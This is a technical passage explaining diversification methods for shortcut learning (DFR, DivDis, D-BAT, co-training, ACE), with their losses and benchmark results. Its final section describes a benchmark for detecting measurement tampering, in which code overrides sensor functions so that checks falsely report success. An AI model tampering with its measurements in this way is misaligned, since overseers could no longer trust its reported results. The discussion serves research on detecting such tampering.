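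Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR in nearly this situation. They trained an encoder without the 240 photographs, and the classifier scored 31.9% in the worst group. Refitting the head on balanced groups that included mismatched photographs raised the score to 89.9%. The encoder, which had been pretrained on ImageNet, could represent the birds well even though background and label had agreed in every Waterbirds image it trained on. But the head needed labelled examples of birds on unusual backgrounds to learn which part of the vector to use. When LaBonte and colleagues used fewer than ten such examples from Waterbirds, refitting the head no longer gave consistent results.

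## Training several heads to disagree: DivDis and D-BAT

Two methods published in 2022, DivDis and D-BAT, can work even when the source data contain no rare examples. In the bird example, they deliberately train one classifier that relies on the bird and another that relies on the background. Both classifiers learn to fit the source labels but to disagree on unlabelled target photographs, some of which must show birds on unusual backgrounds. Someone then labels a few of those photographs to find out which classifier is right.

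Neither method removes the shortcut, since one of the trained classifiers still relies on it. Training only makes the classifiers differ from one another. Choosing one requires outside information, and if the wrong one is chosen, the final system also relies on the shortcut.

### How DivDis trains its heads

DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate", is the method for which Lee and colleagues built the complete-correlation datasets. It puts several heads, usually two, on one shared encoder. One training step goes as follows:

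1. Pass a batch of labelled source examples and a batch of unlabelled target examples through the encoder and all the heads.
2. Compute each head's cross-entropy loss on the source labels, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability.
3. For each pair of heads, estimate the mutual information between their predictions on the target batch. This measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's.
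4. For each head, compare the share of target examples it puts in each class with the share expected in advance.
5. Update the encoder and the heads to lower the weighted sum of these three terms.

For heads $f_i$ with predictions $\hat y_i$, the sum is

$$\sum_i \ell(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

where $\ell(f_i)$ is the source loss, $I$ is the mutual information and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the head's class shares $p(\hat y_i)$ are from the expected shares $p(y)$. A step takes about twice the time and memory of a step of standard training, mostly because the network processes two batches.

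The bird example shows what the mutual-information term does. Suppose the target data contain 250 photographs from each of the four groups and one head already classifies by background. The table compares four possibilities for the other head.

| The other head's rule on target photographs | Same answer as the background head | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Use the background too | 100% | 1 bit |
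| Give the opposite of the background answer | 0% | 1 bit |
| Use the bird | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always answer "waterbird" | 50% | 0 bits |

Lee and colleagues train the heads to be statistically independent by minimising the mutual information between their predictions. Penalising agreement instead would favour a head that always gives the opposite answer to the background head, even though that head still uses only the background. Its mutual information with the background head is as high as an exact copy's, because its answers can be worked out from the background head's. The bird head has zero mutual information with the background head, because the background is unrelated to the bird in these photographs.

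The last row of the table shows why the loss has a third term. A head that gives the same answer for every target photograph is independent of every other head, and it could still fit the source labels by behaving differently on source photographs. The third term penalises such a head for its lopsided predictions. Lee and colleagues usually set the expected class shares to those in the source data. Leaving the term out lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC from 82.4% to 77.5%, but slightly raised it on two of the four versions of CelebA-CC. The exact shares mattered little. On Waterbirds, an expected share of 0.1 still gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

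### Choosing a head with a few labels

To choose a head, Lee and colleagues rank the target examples by how much the heads' predictions differ, ask for labels for the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. With two heads and two classes, each of these labels matches one head's prediction but not the other's.

On the images that stack a digit on a photograph of a car or truck, one label was enough to find the better head, while randomly chosen examples required up to 32 labels. Most of the experiments used two heads and 16 labels.

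For randomly chosen examples, they also prove that the best of $N$ heads has the highest accuracy on the labelled examples with probability at least $1-\delta$, given

$$m=\frac{2(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. If the bird head is right 90% of the time and the background head 50%, 55 labels are enough for 95% certainty. The number does not depend on the size of the network, because the labels only have to choose between finished classifiers.

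A person can sometimes choose the right head without any target labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the image regions behind a prediction, on a source image that stacked a digit and a vehicle. Both heads gave the same label, but one responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the label should depend on the vehicle can pick the right head from that one image.

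Some of the same researchers later combined many heads in a weighted mixture instead of choosing one. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the heads' weights using one to five labelled examples from a new user or domain. It applies this method to reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI system's answers. In these models, different heads can capture different people's preferences.

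### Tests of DivDis

The simplest test used points on a plane. All source points lay in the upper left quadrant, which had one label, or the lower right, which had the other, so horizontal and vertical position predicted the label equally well. The target points covered all four quadrants, and horizontal position was the intended feature. Two DivDis heads at first learned similar boundaries, then separated after about 100 steps, one using horizontal position and the other vertical. This also worked when Lee and colleagues added noise that made the intended feature harder to learn. With 20 heads, the boundaries covered the whole range of straight lines that fit the source points.

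They then tested DivDis on datasets with complete correlation. The table shows worst-group accuracy. For the CelebA versions, the label comes before the shortcut.

| Test set | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC: open mouth, lipstick | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC: attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
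| CelebA-CC: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 34.0% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC: heavy make-up, big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did best on five of the six, but the comparison is uneven. DivDis had unlabelled target data and 16 target labels. The other methods had neither, and they rely on rare examples that these source data do not contain. Lee and colleagues call it a naive point of comparison.

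A fairer test gave every method the same number of labelled target examples, from 4 to 128. One alternative added these examples to the source data and trained in the standard way, and the other used them to refit the last layer with DFR. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with 4 labels beat both alternatives with 128 labels. DivDis also beat them when its labelled examples were chosen at random. The alternatives have to learn the intended feature's weights from the labelled examples, while DivDis uses the examples only to choose a head. The test still favoured DivDis in one way, because only DivDis used the unlabelled target data.

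Using target labels to choose between heads does not alone explain DivDis's result. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently on Waterbirds-CC and used target labels to choose the better one, worst-group accuracy was 36.0%. Two networks trained in the standard way both tend to learn the background, so neither is a good choice.

Experiments on ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA tested whether researchers can choose DivDis's settings without group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy when they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy and when they chose them by average accuracy.

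| Method | Waterbirds, by worst group | Waterbirds, by average | CelebA, by worst group | CelebA, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

DivDis did better than Just Train Twice on both datasets when no group labels were used for tuning, but Just Train Twice was 26 points better on CelebA when they were. DivDis's average accuracy on held-out source data also correlated with its worst-group accuracy, so source labels alone may be enough to tune it.

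The other two tests used medical images. In CXR-14, a collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest tube. DivDis raised the AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.717 to 0.737 in patients without a tube, and lowered it from 0.904 to 0.902 in those with one. Pseudo-labelling, which trains a network on its own predictions for the unlabelled images, reached 0.721 in patients without a tube, so the extra images alone don't explain most of the gain. But the gain is small, and Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a tube, which requires someone to label the shortcut.

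Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital absent from the source data. Nobody had identified a particular shortcut in this dataset in advance. With about 456,000 labelled and 600,000 unlabelled images, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy. The best of the five other methods that used unlabelled images reached 86.7%, and adversarial training to hide an image's origin reached 68.4%.

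### D-BAT trains one classifier at a time

D-BAT, short for "Diversity-By-disAgreement Training", comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. It starts with a network $h_1$ from standard training, which will probably rely on the simplest feature. With $h_1$ fixed, it trains a separate network $h_2$ to fit the source labels and contradict $h_1$ on unlabelled data. For two classes, the penalty for agreeing on an unlabelled example $x$ is

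$$A(x)=-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. If $h_1$ gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 and $h_2$ does too, the penalty is 1.71. If $h_2$ gives it 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20. Training minimises the source loss of $h_2$ plus $\alpha$ times this penalty. With more than two classes, D-BAT treats one network's predicted class as the positive class and groups all the others together.

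D-BAT is based on a worst-case argument. The target labels are unknown, but if some classifier is right on both source and target data, then $h_1$'s target error is at most its disagreement on the target data with the most different classifier that also fits the source. D-BAT looks for that classifier. For two binary features that both agree with the label on every source example, Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if $h_1$ uses one feature, $h_2$ will use the other. They assume that the unlabelled data contain only examples on which the two features disagree.

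D-BAT differs from DivDis in two main ways. It trains classifiers to give opposite answers rather than independent ones, and it uses a separate network for each classifier, whereas DivDis trains all its heads at once with a shared encoder. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both networks together, but found that this was unstable and more likely to produce complicated rules. Doing so could also lose the simplest classifier, which is sometimes the right one.

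The D-BAT paper tested pairs of networks on six datasets and reported the better network of each pair, chosen by validation accuracy. The unlabelled data came from the target distribution in some tests and from a different distribution in others.

| Test set | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabelled target data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
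| Digit stacked on clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit stacked on car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The spurious feature was perfectly correlated with the label in the first three datasets. For the car-and-truck task, most of the gain disappeared with the other unlabelled images, which paired digits with animals and other objects but contained no cars or trucks. For coloured digits and clothing, unrelated images worked almost as well as target data, though the coloured-digit test used only five of the ten digits as classes, and standard training scored 27.1% on it. D-BAT made no clear difference to a single network on Office-Home, which contains everyday objects in several visual styles. On Camelyon17, D-BAT scored 88.8% and DivDis scored 90.4% using the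 same unlabelled validation images but different network designs.

Pagliardini and colleagues also describe how D-BAT can fail. If source and unlabelled images are easy to tell apart, $h_2$ can learn to recognise the unlabelled ones and reverse its answers only on those, so it disagrees with $h_1$ without learning a new feature. Large networks learned this solution more easily and needed a smaller $\alpha$. The best values of $\alpha$ ranged from one millionth to 1. If $h_1$ already classifies the target data correctly, strong pressure to disagree can also make $h_2$ worse.

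The choice of disagreement loss can cause another problem. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that minimising either of two related losses may not maximise disagreement, even in the ideal case. One of these losses was designed to estimate a classifier's possible error on new data. The paper proposes a replacement loss that could also be used in methods like D-BAT.

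### The mix rate of the unlabelled data

Pagliardini and colleagues argued that mutual information was the wrong measure. In their version of the task with points on a plane, the unlabelled points lay only in the two quadrants missing from the source data. The left-right and upper-lower classifiers give opposite answers for every such point, which maximizes their mutual information. A diagonal boundary, which mixes the two features, gives the lowest mutual information. But Lee and colleagues had used unlabelled points from all four quadrants, where the two classifiers agree half the time and are independent.

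Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, showed that each method suits a different kind of unlabelled data ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). What matters is the mix rate, or how often the shortcut and the intended feature disagree in the unlabelled data. To compare only the losses, they also built a version of DivDis that trains one classifier at a time. In the task with points on a plane, they fixed the first classifier to the upper-lower shortcut and derived what the second would learn:

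| Mix rate | Second classifier with D-BAT | Second classifier with sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | left or right, as intended | a diagonal boundary |
| 50% | upper or lower, with the answers reversed | left or right, as intended |

At a mix rate of 50%, half of the unlabelled points look like source points. D-BAT penalises the second classifier for agreeing with the shortcut on these points too, even though the shortcut gives the correct label. The derivation assumes that classifiers output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the penalty for agreeing on even one such point infinite, so the second classifier gets every source label wrong. In experiments with ordinary probabilities, the boundary turned gradually as the mix rate changed. Sequential DivDis has the opposite problem. Its objective favours a classifier that agrees with the shortcut half the time, and at a mix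 rate of 75% its best boundary is tilted 34 degrees away from the intended one.

Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern with stacked images. D-BAT worked best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and accuracy was up to 30 points lower at other mix rates. Both methods' accuracy fell to chance as the mix rate approached zero, where the unlabelled data no longer distinguish the features. Choosing the best weight for the disagreement loss at each mix rate did not solve the problem.

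The effect was much smaller on a complete-correlation version of CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. These are average accuracies:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method was most accurate at the mix rate the theory predicts, but its accuracy changed by less than two points at the other method's best mix rate. D-BAT's original tests also paired digits and clothing at random in the target data, which gives a mix rate of 50%, and D-BAT still reached 94.8% accuracy. One likely reason is that $h_2$ cannot easily contradict $h_1$ on unlabelled images that look just like the source images $h_2$ has to classify correctly.

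DivDis's best-known result, on Waterbirds-CC, used unlabelled data from the balanced validation set, which has a mix rate of 50%, the value at which DivDis works best. Photographs collected in the wild would probably contain far fewer ducks in forests, and counting them would require labels. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the mix rate and combining the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate. ACE, covered in the next section, instead limits the disagreement to some of the examples.

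### Why the network and its pretraining matter

Disagreement alone does not lead to the intended feature. Benoit and colleagues prove that $n$ target examples with two classes can have $2n-1$ labellings such that any two agree on at most half of the examples and none is correct on more than half.

An example with four photographs shows this. If the correct labels are 0000, each pair of the seven labellings 0101, 0011, 0110, 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001 differs on at least two photographs, yet none of the seven gets more than two photographs right. A network flexible enough to produce any labelling could learn any of these while fitting the source data. The methods work only because networks learn some rules more readily than others, and the intended rule has to be among those they learn readily.

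To see how much this matters, Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. They reported the score of the better classifier in each pair, so choosing the wrong one would lower these results. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC for six of the combinations. ViT, the vision transformer, is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. MoCo-v2, DINO and MAE are ways of pretraining on images without labels.

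| Network and pretraining | Standard training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |

For both methods, the best combination of architecture and pretraining was a ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet labels, which their developers had used. The next best was 10 points worse for D-BAT and 21 points worse for DivDis. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which combination would work best, since the ViT with MAE pretraining had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the pretrained networks.

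The best network also depended on the dataset. On Office-Home, the ViT pretrained with ImageNet labels did best, scoring 79.2% with D-BAT and 70.7% with DivDis. Standard training of the same network reached 75.9%, so DivDis lowered the network's score.

DivDis's 70.5% is also 12 points below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues used another copy of Waterbirds and switched off DivDis's data augmentation, which alters training images at random. They don't say how much of the difference each change accounts for.

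Which network works best can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a two-class task from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with two artificial shortcuts. A simple fully connected network learned one shortcut and a ResNet-18 learned the other. They kept the source data fixed and changed only the unlabelled photographs given to D-BAT. When the fully connected network's shortcut was always wrong on those photographs and the other shortcut was right half the time, the fully connected network scored 89.2% and the ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. When they swapped the shortcuts' roles, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. D-BAT therefore succeeded when the unlabelled data contradicted the shortcut its first network had learned.

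Adding classifiers did not make up for a poor choice of network. With the second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT stayed at 57.1% as the number of classifiers rose from two to five, and DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%. On Office-Home, D-BAT gained less than one point and DivDis lost almost three. DivDis got worse with many heads, in tests of up to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging the disagreement loss over all pairs of heads makes it hard to minimise.

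More than two heads can still help when more than two features predict the label. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label perfectly in the source data. Going from two heads to four raised the accuracy of the best head for house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%, and that of the best head for clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. For vehicle photographs, the hardest feature, the best head's accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, barely above chance, while a network trained to use the vehicles reached 68.7%.

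### Starting with networks that see different things

DivDis and D-BAT start with similar classifiers and push them apart. Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, start with networks that cannot use the same features, then train them to learn from each other. One network receives only the edges in an image, which removes most of the colour and texture. The other, a BagNet, looks only at small patches, so it can use colour and texture but not the overall shape. The procedure, called co-training, goes as follows:

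1. Train each network on the labelled source images.
2. Let each network label the unlabelled images, and pool the labels about which each is most confident.
3. Train both networks further on the pooled labels, and repeat with a growing share of the unlabelled images.
4. Train an ordinary network from scratch on the final labels.

Jain and colleagues tested this on CelebA with gender as the label and hair colour as the shortcut. The labelled images showed only blond women and non-blond men, while hair colour and gender were independent in the unlabelled images. The table shows average accuracy. "Self-training" means a network learned only from its own labels for the unlabelled images.

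| Network | Labelled images only | Self-training | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges only | 80.9% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| Small patches only | 69.4% | 64.9% | 91.4% |

The ordinary network trained on the final labels reached 92.0%, while one trained on labels from a self-trained ordinary network reached 71.9%. The patch network also improved the edge network, so the patch network must have learned something useful besides hair colour.

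In another test, they tinted photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles according to their class. The patch network reached 55.3% accuracy with co-training, compared with 13.5% with self-training. But it added little to the final network, which reached 57.9%, compared with 57.8% using the edge network's labels alone.

Co-training uses no target labels, but it depends on knowing something about the shortcut. Both shortcuts in these tests were colours, which edge detection mostly removes. If both networks could use the shortcut, their pooled labels could reinforce it. This might happen with a lake, whose shoreline and ripples show up as edges. The method also needs unlabelled images in which the shortcut fails, because otherwise the edge network's labels would never conflict with it.

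## Limiting disagreement to some of the examples: ACE

DivDis works best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, but the rate in ordinary photographs is probably much lower. ACE (2025) trains two heads to disagree only on the examples where they already disagree most, and the user sets the number of examples.

### The HappyFaces test

In 2022 the company Aligned AI described a test called HappyFaces in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has "HAPPY" on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled images contain all four combinations.

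A network trained in the standard way might well learn to read the word, which is more prominent than the expression. That is a mistake if the designers want to recognise emotions, but correct if they want to extract text. The labels fit both tasks, so neither feature counts as the intended one in this test. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression. A person then chooses between them by labelling one image on which they disagree, such as a smiling face marked "SAD".

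The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on images divided equally among the four combinations. If both classifiers read the word perfectly, they would get 100% for the word and 50% for the expression, an average of 75%. Only a score above 75% shows that an algorithm has separated the features.

Aligned AI set two targets, both of which favor methods that work at low mix rates. One is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right more than 90% of the time, and the other is the average score over mix rates from 0% to 30%. A method that the company had not yet published scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% across that range.

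A reader of the post suggested a simpler solution, which is to sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labelled images to identify the two ordinary ones. The other two clusters would contain the conflicting images, and labelling them in the two possible ways would give the two classifiers. The reader expected this to do worse than a method that also uses the labels to form the clusters. Like GEORGE, it would also fail if the images clustered by something else, such as age or hairstyle.

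### How ACE selects examples

Daniels and colleagues published ACE in September 2025. ACE is Aligned AI's abbreviation of "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". The company paid for part of the work. Two of the paper's six authors, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, are its cofounders, according to Kahn (2023) in *Fortune*.

Like DivDis, ACE trains two heads on a shared encoder, but the user also supplies a number $\bar r$, a lower bound on the mix rate. One training step goes as follows:

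1. Pass 32 source examples and 64 target examples through the encoder and both heads.
2. Compute each head's cross-entropy loss on the source labels.
3. For each target example, multiply the heads' probabilities to find how likely they are to disagree, separately for each direction (the first head answers 0 and the second 1, or the reverse).
4. Select the examples with the highest probabilities of disagreement. With $\bar r=0.1$, ACE selects six of the 64.
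5. Treat each selected disagreement as if it were correct, and compute both heads' cross-entropy loss on it. Ignore the other 58 examples.
6. Update the encoder and the heads to lower the source loss plus a multiple of the disagreement loss.

If $S$ is the set of selected examples, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two different answers chosen for example $x_i$, the disagreement loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\big(\log p_1(a_i\mid x_i)+\log p_2(b_i\mid x_i)\big)$$

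Suppose the first head gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.6 for a duck in a forest, and the second gives it 0.3. The probability that the first answers "waterbird" and the second "landbird" is $0.6\times0.7=0.42$. For a duck on a lake, both heads give "waterbird" 0.95, so this probability is only 0.05. ACE therefore selects only the duck in the forest, where its loss is 0.87, and trains the heads towards "waterbird" probabilities of 1 and 0 respectively. D-BAT's penalty would be 0.62 for the duck in the forest and 2.35 for the duck on the lake, so it would push the heads to disagree most strongly on the photograph where they ought to agree.

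ACE is a form of self-training, which can reinforce early mistakes. At first, both heads may use the background and differ only by chance, so the photographs ACE selects may not show birds on unusual backgrounds. Daniels and colleagues therefore start the lower bound at zero and raise it in equal steps with each pass through the data. The heads first separate on a few examples, and these influence which examples ACE selects next. In a test without this schedule, accuracy at low mix rates was much worse with a final bound of 0.5 but only slightly worse with one of 0.1.

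### Choosing settings without target labels

When the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label in the source data, accuracy on held-out source data cannot show whether the heads have learned different features. The ACE experiments therefore used the total loss on held-out data to choose settings. This loss is the sum of the source loss and the disagreement loss on unlabelled target examples.

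For ACE, this total correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate. Source loss alone was uninformative for DivDis and misleading for ACE, where a lower source loss went with more test errors. Lee and colleagues reported a more favourable result for DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds, where the correlation between background and bird type is incomplete.

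Daniels and colleagues tuned each method at the datasets' default mix rates, mostly near 50%, and kept the same settings at other rates. This avoids tuning ACE and the other methods with target labels, but it may disadvantage D-BAT, because the best weight for its disagreement loss probably depends on the mix rate.

### When the correct heads minimise the loss

Daniels and colleagues also compared the three disagreement losses mathematically. They asked when the lowest possible loss goes to a correct pair of heads, in which one head always follows the bird and the other always follows the background. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If a loss lacks it, better optimisation can move the heads away from the correct pair.

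| Disagreement loss | The correct pair has the lowest possible loss if | With balanced features |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | the features are statistically independent in the target data | mix rate of 50% |
| D-BAT | the features disagree on every target example | mix rate of 100% |
| ACE | the lower bound is no higher than the true mix rate | any mix rate from the bound upwards |

DivDis minimises mutual information, so it needs independent features. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of target examples for which the two features have the value 1, independent features disagree at the rate

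$$r^{*}=q_1(1-q_2)+(1-q_1)q_2$$

The mix rate at which two features are independent is 50% whenever either feature is balanced, but it can be quite different when both are skewed. In the version of CelebA-CC with hair colour and gender, one in fifty mismatched images shows a blond man, and the rest show dark-haired women. Hair colour and gender are then independent at a mix rate of about 75%.

A mix rate of 10% shows how DivDis can go wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 target photographs, half of them of waterbirds and half with water in the background, and bird and background disagree in 100. Knowing the background then lets you guess the bird with 90% accuracy. The mutual information between the correct heads is

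$$1+0.1\log_2 0.1+0.9\log_2 0.9\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

DivDis penalises the correct heads for making dependent predictions, although bird and background really are dependent in these photographs. If each head used each answer half the time, the heads would have to disagree on 500 of the 1,000 photographs to bring the penalty to zero. Bird and background disagree in only 100, so the heads would also have to disagree on at least 400 of the other 900, and one head would be wrong each time. The source loss discourages these errors, because those 900 photographs look like source photographs, which both heads must label correctly. The result therefore depends on how strongly each loss is weighted.

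D-BAT penalises the correct pair even more. If each head gives its answer a probability of 0.9, the average penalty over the 1,000 photographs is 1.56. If the probability is 0.99, the average rises to 3.53, because the penalty for the 900 agreements grows.

With a lower bound of 0.1, ACE selects 100 photographs. The correct heads disagree with certainty on exactly 100, so their loss is zero. With a bound of 0.5, ACE would have to select 500 photographs, including 400 on which the correct heads agree, and it would train the heads to make mistakes on those 400.

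A bound that is too low causes a different problem. If the true mix rate is 50% and the bound is 0.1, the correct pair still has a loss of zero, but so does a pair that disagrees on 100 of the 500 mismatched photographs and gives the background's answer on the other 400. Daniels and colleagues point out that being a proper scoring rule is necessary but not sufficient. The standard training loss is also a proper scoring rule, because it ignores the target data and so cannot penalize the correct pair.

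### Tests at five mix rates

The main experiment covered six datasets with complete correlation:

- points on a plane
- digits stacked on clothing
- digits stacked on cars or trucks
- Waterbirds-CC
- CelebA-CC, with hair colour and gender
- the two-label version of MultiNLI-CC

Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% in five settings and repeated each run with three random seeds. They compared DivDis and D-BAT with two versions of ACE, one with a lower bound of 0.1 and the other 0.5. They used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

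Results broadly followed the theory. ACE did better than the other methods when its lower bound was correct and close to the true mix rate, while DivDis and D-BAT were sensitive to mix rates other than the ones that suit them. This agrees with what Benoit and colleagues had found for DivDis and D-BAT on stacked images. (They report the "spurious ratio", which is one minus the mix rate.)

On Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had about the best worst-group accuracy across the range of mix rates. The theory does not predict this result at mix rates of 10% and 25%, where the bound is too high. The gradual schedule is probably part of the reason, since it helped this version most at low mix rates.

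On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, one of DivDis's heads learned the intended feature more accurately than the other learned the shortcut, even though the labels fit both features equally well and standard training tends to learn the shortcut. A method that is good at finding the intended feature may therefore look worse on a test that scores both heads, as the main comparison did.

Several experimental choices may have favoured ACE. Because D-BAT trains separate networks, the researchers halved its batch size and gave each network half the training time. They also changed the task with points on a plane, grouping them into four tight clusters instead of spreading them evenly. Self-training tends to work well on clustered data, because a correct answer for one point is usually correct for its neighbours.

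ACE also requires the user to choose between a separate lower bound for each direction of disagreement and one bound for both together, and the better choice depends on the target data. Separate bounds worked better on the three datasets with balanced groups, and a combined bound worked better on the other three. The difference was large, and the main results use the better option for each dataset.

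In CelebA-CC, for example, blond men make up 1% of the target images at a mix rate of 50%. If the user splits a bound of 0.5 equally, ACE must find 16 blond men in every batch of 64 images, but a batch contains fewer than one on average. A combined bound lets ACE fill the selection with dark-haired women. Choosing correctly between a split and a combined bound in advance requires knowing roughly how common each kind of mismatch is.

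### Results on ordinary Waterbirds

The researchers also tested ACE on the original Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete. They trained both heads on the bird labels without the gradual schedule. The table gives average accuracy for each feature and worst-group accuracy for birds, with the spread between runs.

| Method | Birds, average | Background, average | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
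| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.7% ± 1.1 | 70.9% ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0% ± 3.2 | 72.9% ± 1.3 | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 88.9% ± 1.3 | 74.0% ± 3.6 | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| Standard training | 84.7% ± 2.9 | 63.1% ± 2.9 | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% ± 19.4 | 68.7% ± 1.5 | 33.1% ± 23.4 |

ACE leads DivDis by 3.2 points in the worst group, but that is smaller than the spread of DivDis's results and could easily be due to chance. Its lead on background accuracy is much clearer, at almost 18 points. The second lead matters if the aim is to present a person with two clean alternatives, but it helps little if the user only wants a bird classifier.

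The lower bound of 0.5 exactly matched the proportion of target photographs that are mismatched. With a bound of 0.1, which is also valid in theory, worst-group accuracy was 17 points lower and close to that of standard training.

The researchers used true labels to decide which head to score on birds and which on backgrounds. The results therefore assume that whoever chooses between the heads always chooses correctly.

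All the worst-group scores are low compared with earlier work. Even ACE's best score in the table is below what Liu et al. and Kirichenko et al. got from standard training. The set-ups differ, so the table is better evidence of how the methods compare with each other than of how well any of them can perform.

In a variant of the experiment, one head learned from bird labels and the other from background labels. D-BAT's worst-group accuracy improved most, from 33.1% to 50.3%, probably because its first network now learned the background more cleanly, which gave the second a better rule to disagree with. ACE with a bound of 0.5 rose to 75.6% ± 7.0, while DivDis stayed about the same at 66.9% ± 3.2. Group DRO reached 91.4% with the same labels, so reweighting the groups would be better for anyone who has both sets of labels for source data with some mismatched examples.

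### Estimating the lower bound

The user of ACE has to guess how often the features disagree before knowing what they are. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating this rate from unlabelled data. ACE averages its disagreement loss over the selected examples, so raising the bound should not change the loss much as long as enough mismatched examples exist. Once the bound passes the true mix rate, ACE has to select examples on which the correct heads agree, and the loss should rise. The best bound is then the highest one before the loss rises.

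They tested this on the four image datasets by training ACE many times with different values for the total bound and the bound for the rarer kind of disagreement. The rise in the loss was very clear for the stacked images and moderately clear for Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. The simple rule of choosing the highest bound whose loss is among the lowest 20% gave reasonable results.

However, they chose the 20% threshold after looking at the true mix rates and the test accuracy, and nobody has shown that it works on a dataset where these are unknown. The search also requires many training runs. The rise in the loss may be harder to see when the heads are only partly accurate, as on photographs.

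### Detecting false measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem in supervising AI systems. Developers often cannot observe directly whether a system has achieved a goal, so they rely on measurements, such as whether a program passes its tests. A system could make the measurements look good without achieving the goal. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for testing whether a classifier can detect when this happens.

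In the simplest one, each example is a piece of Python code about a vault that at first contains a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" carry out several actions. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector's code has replaced the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

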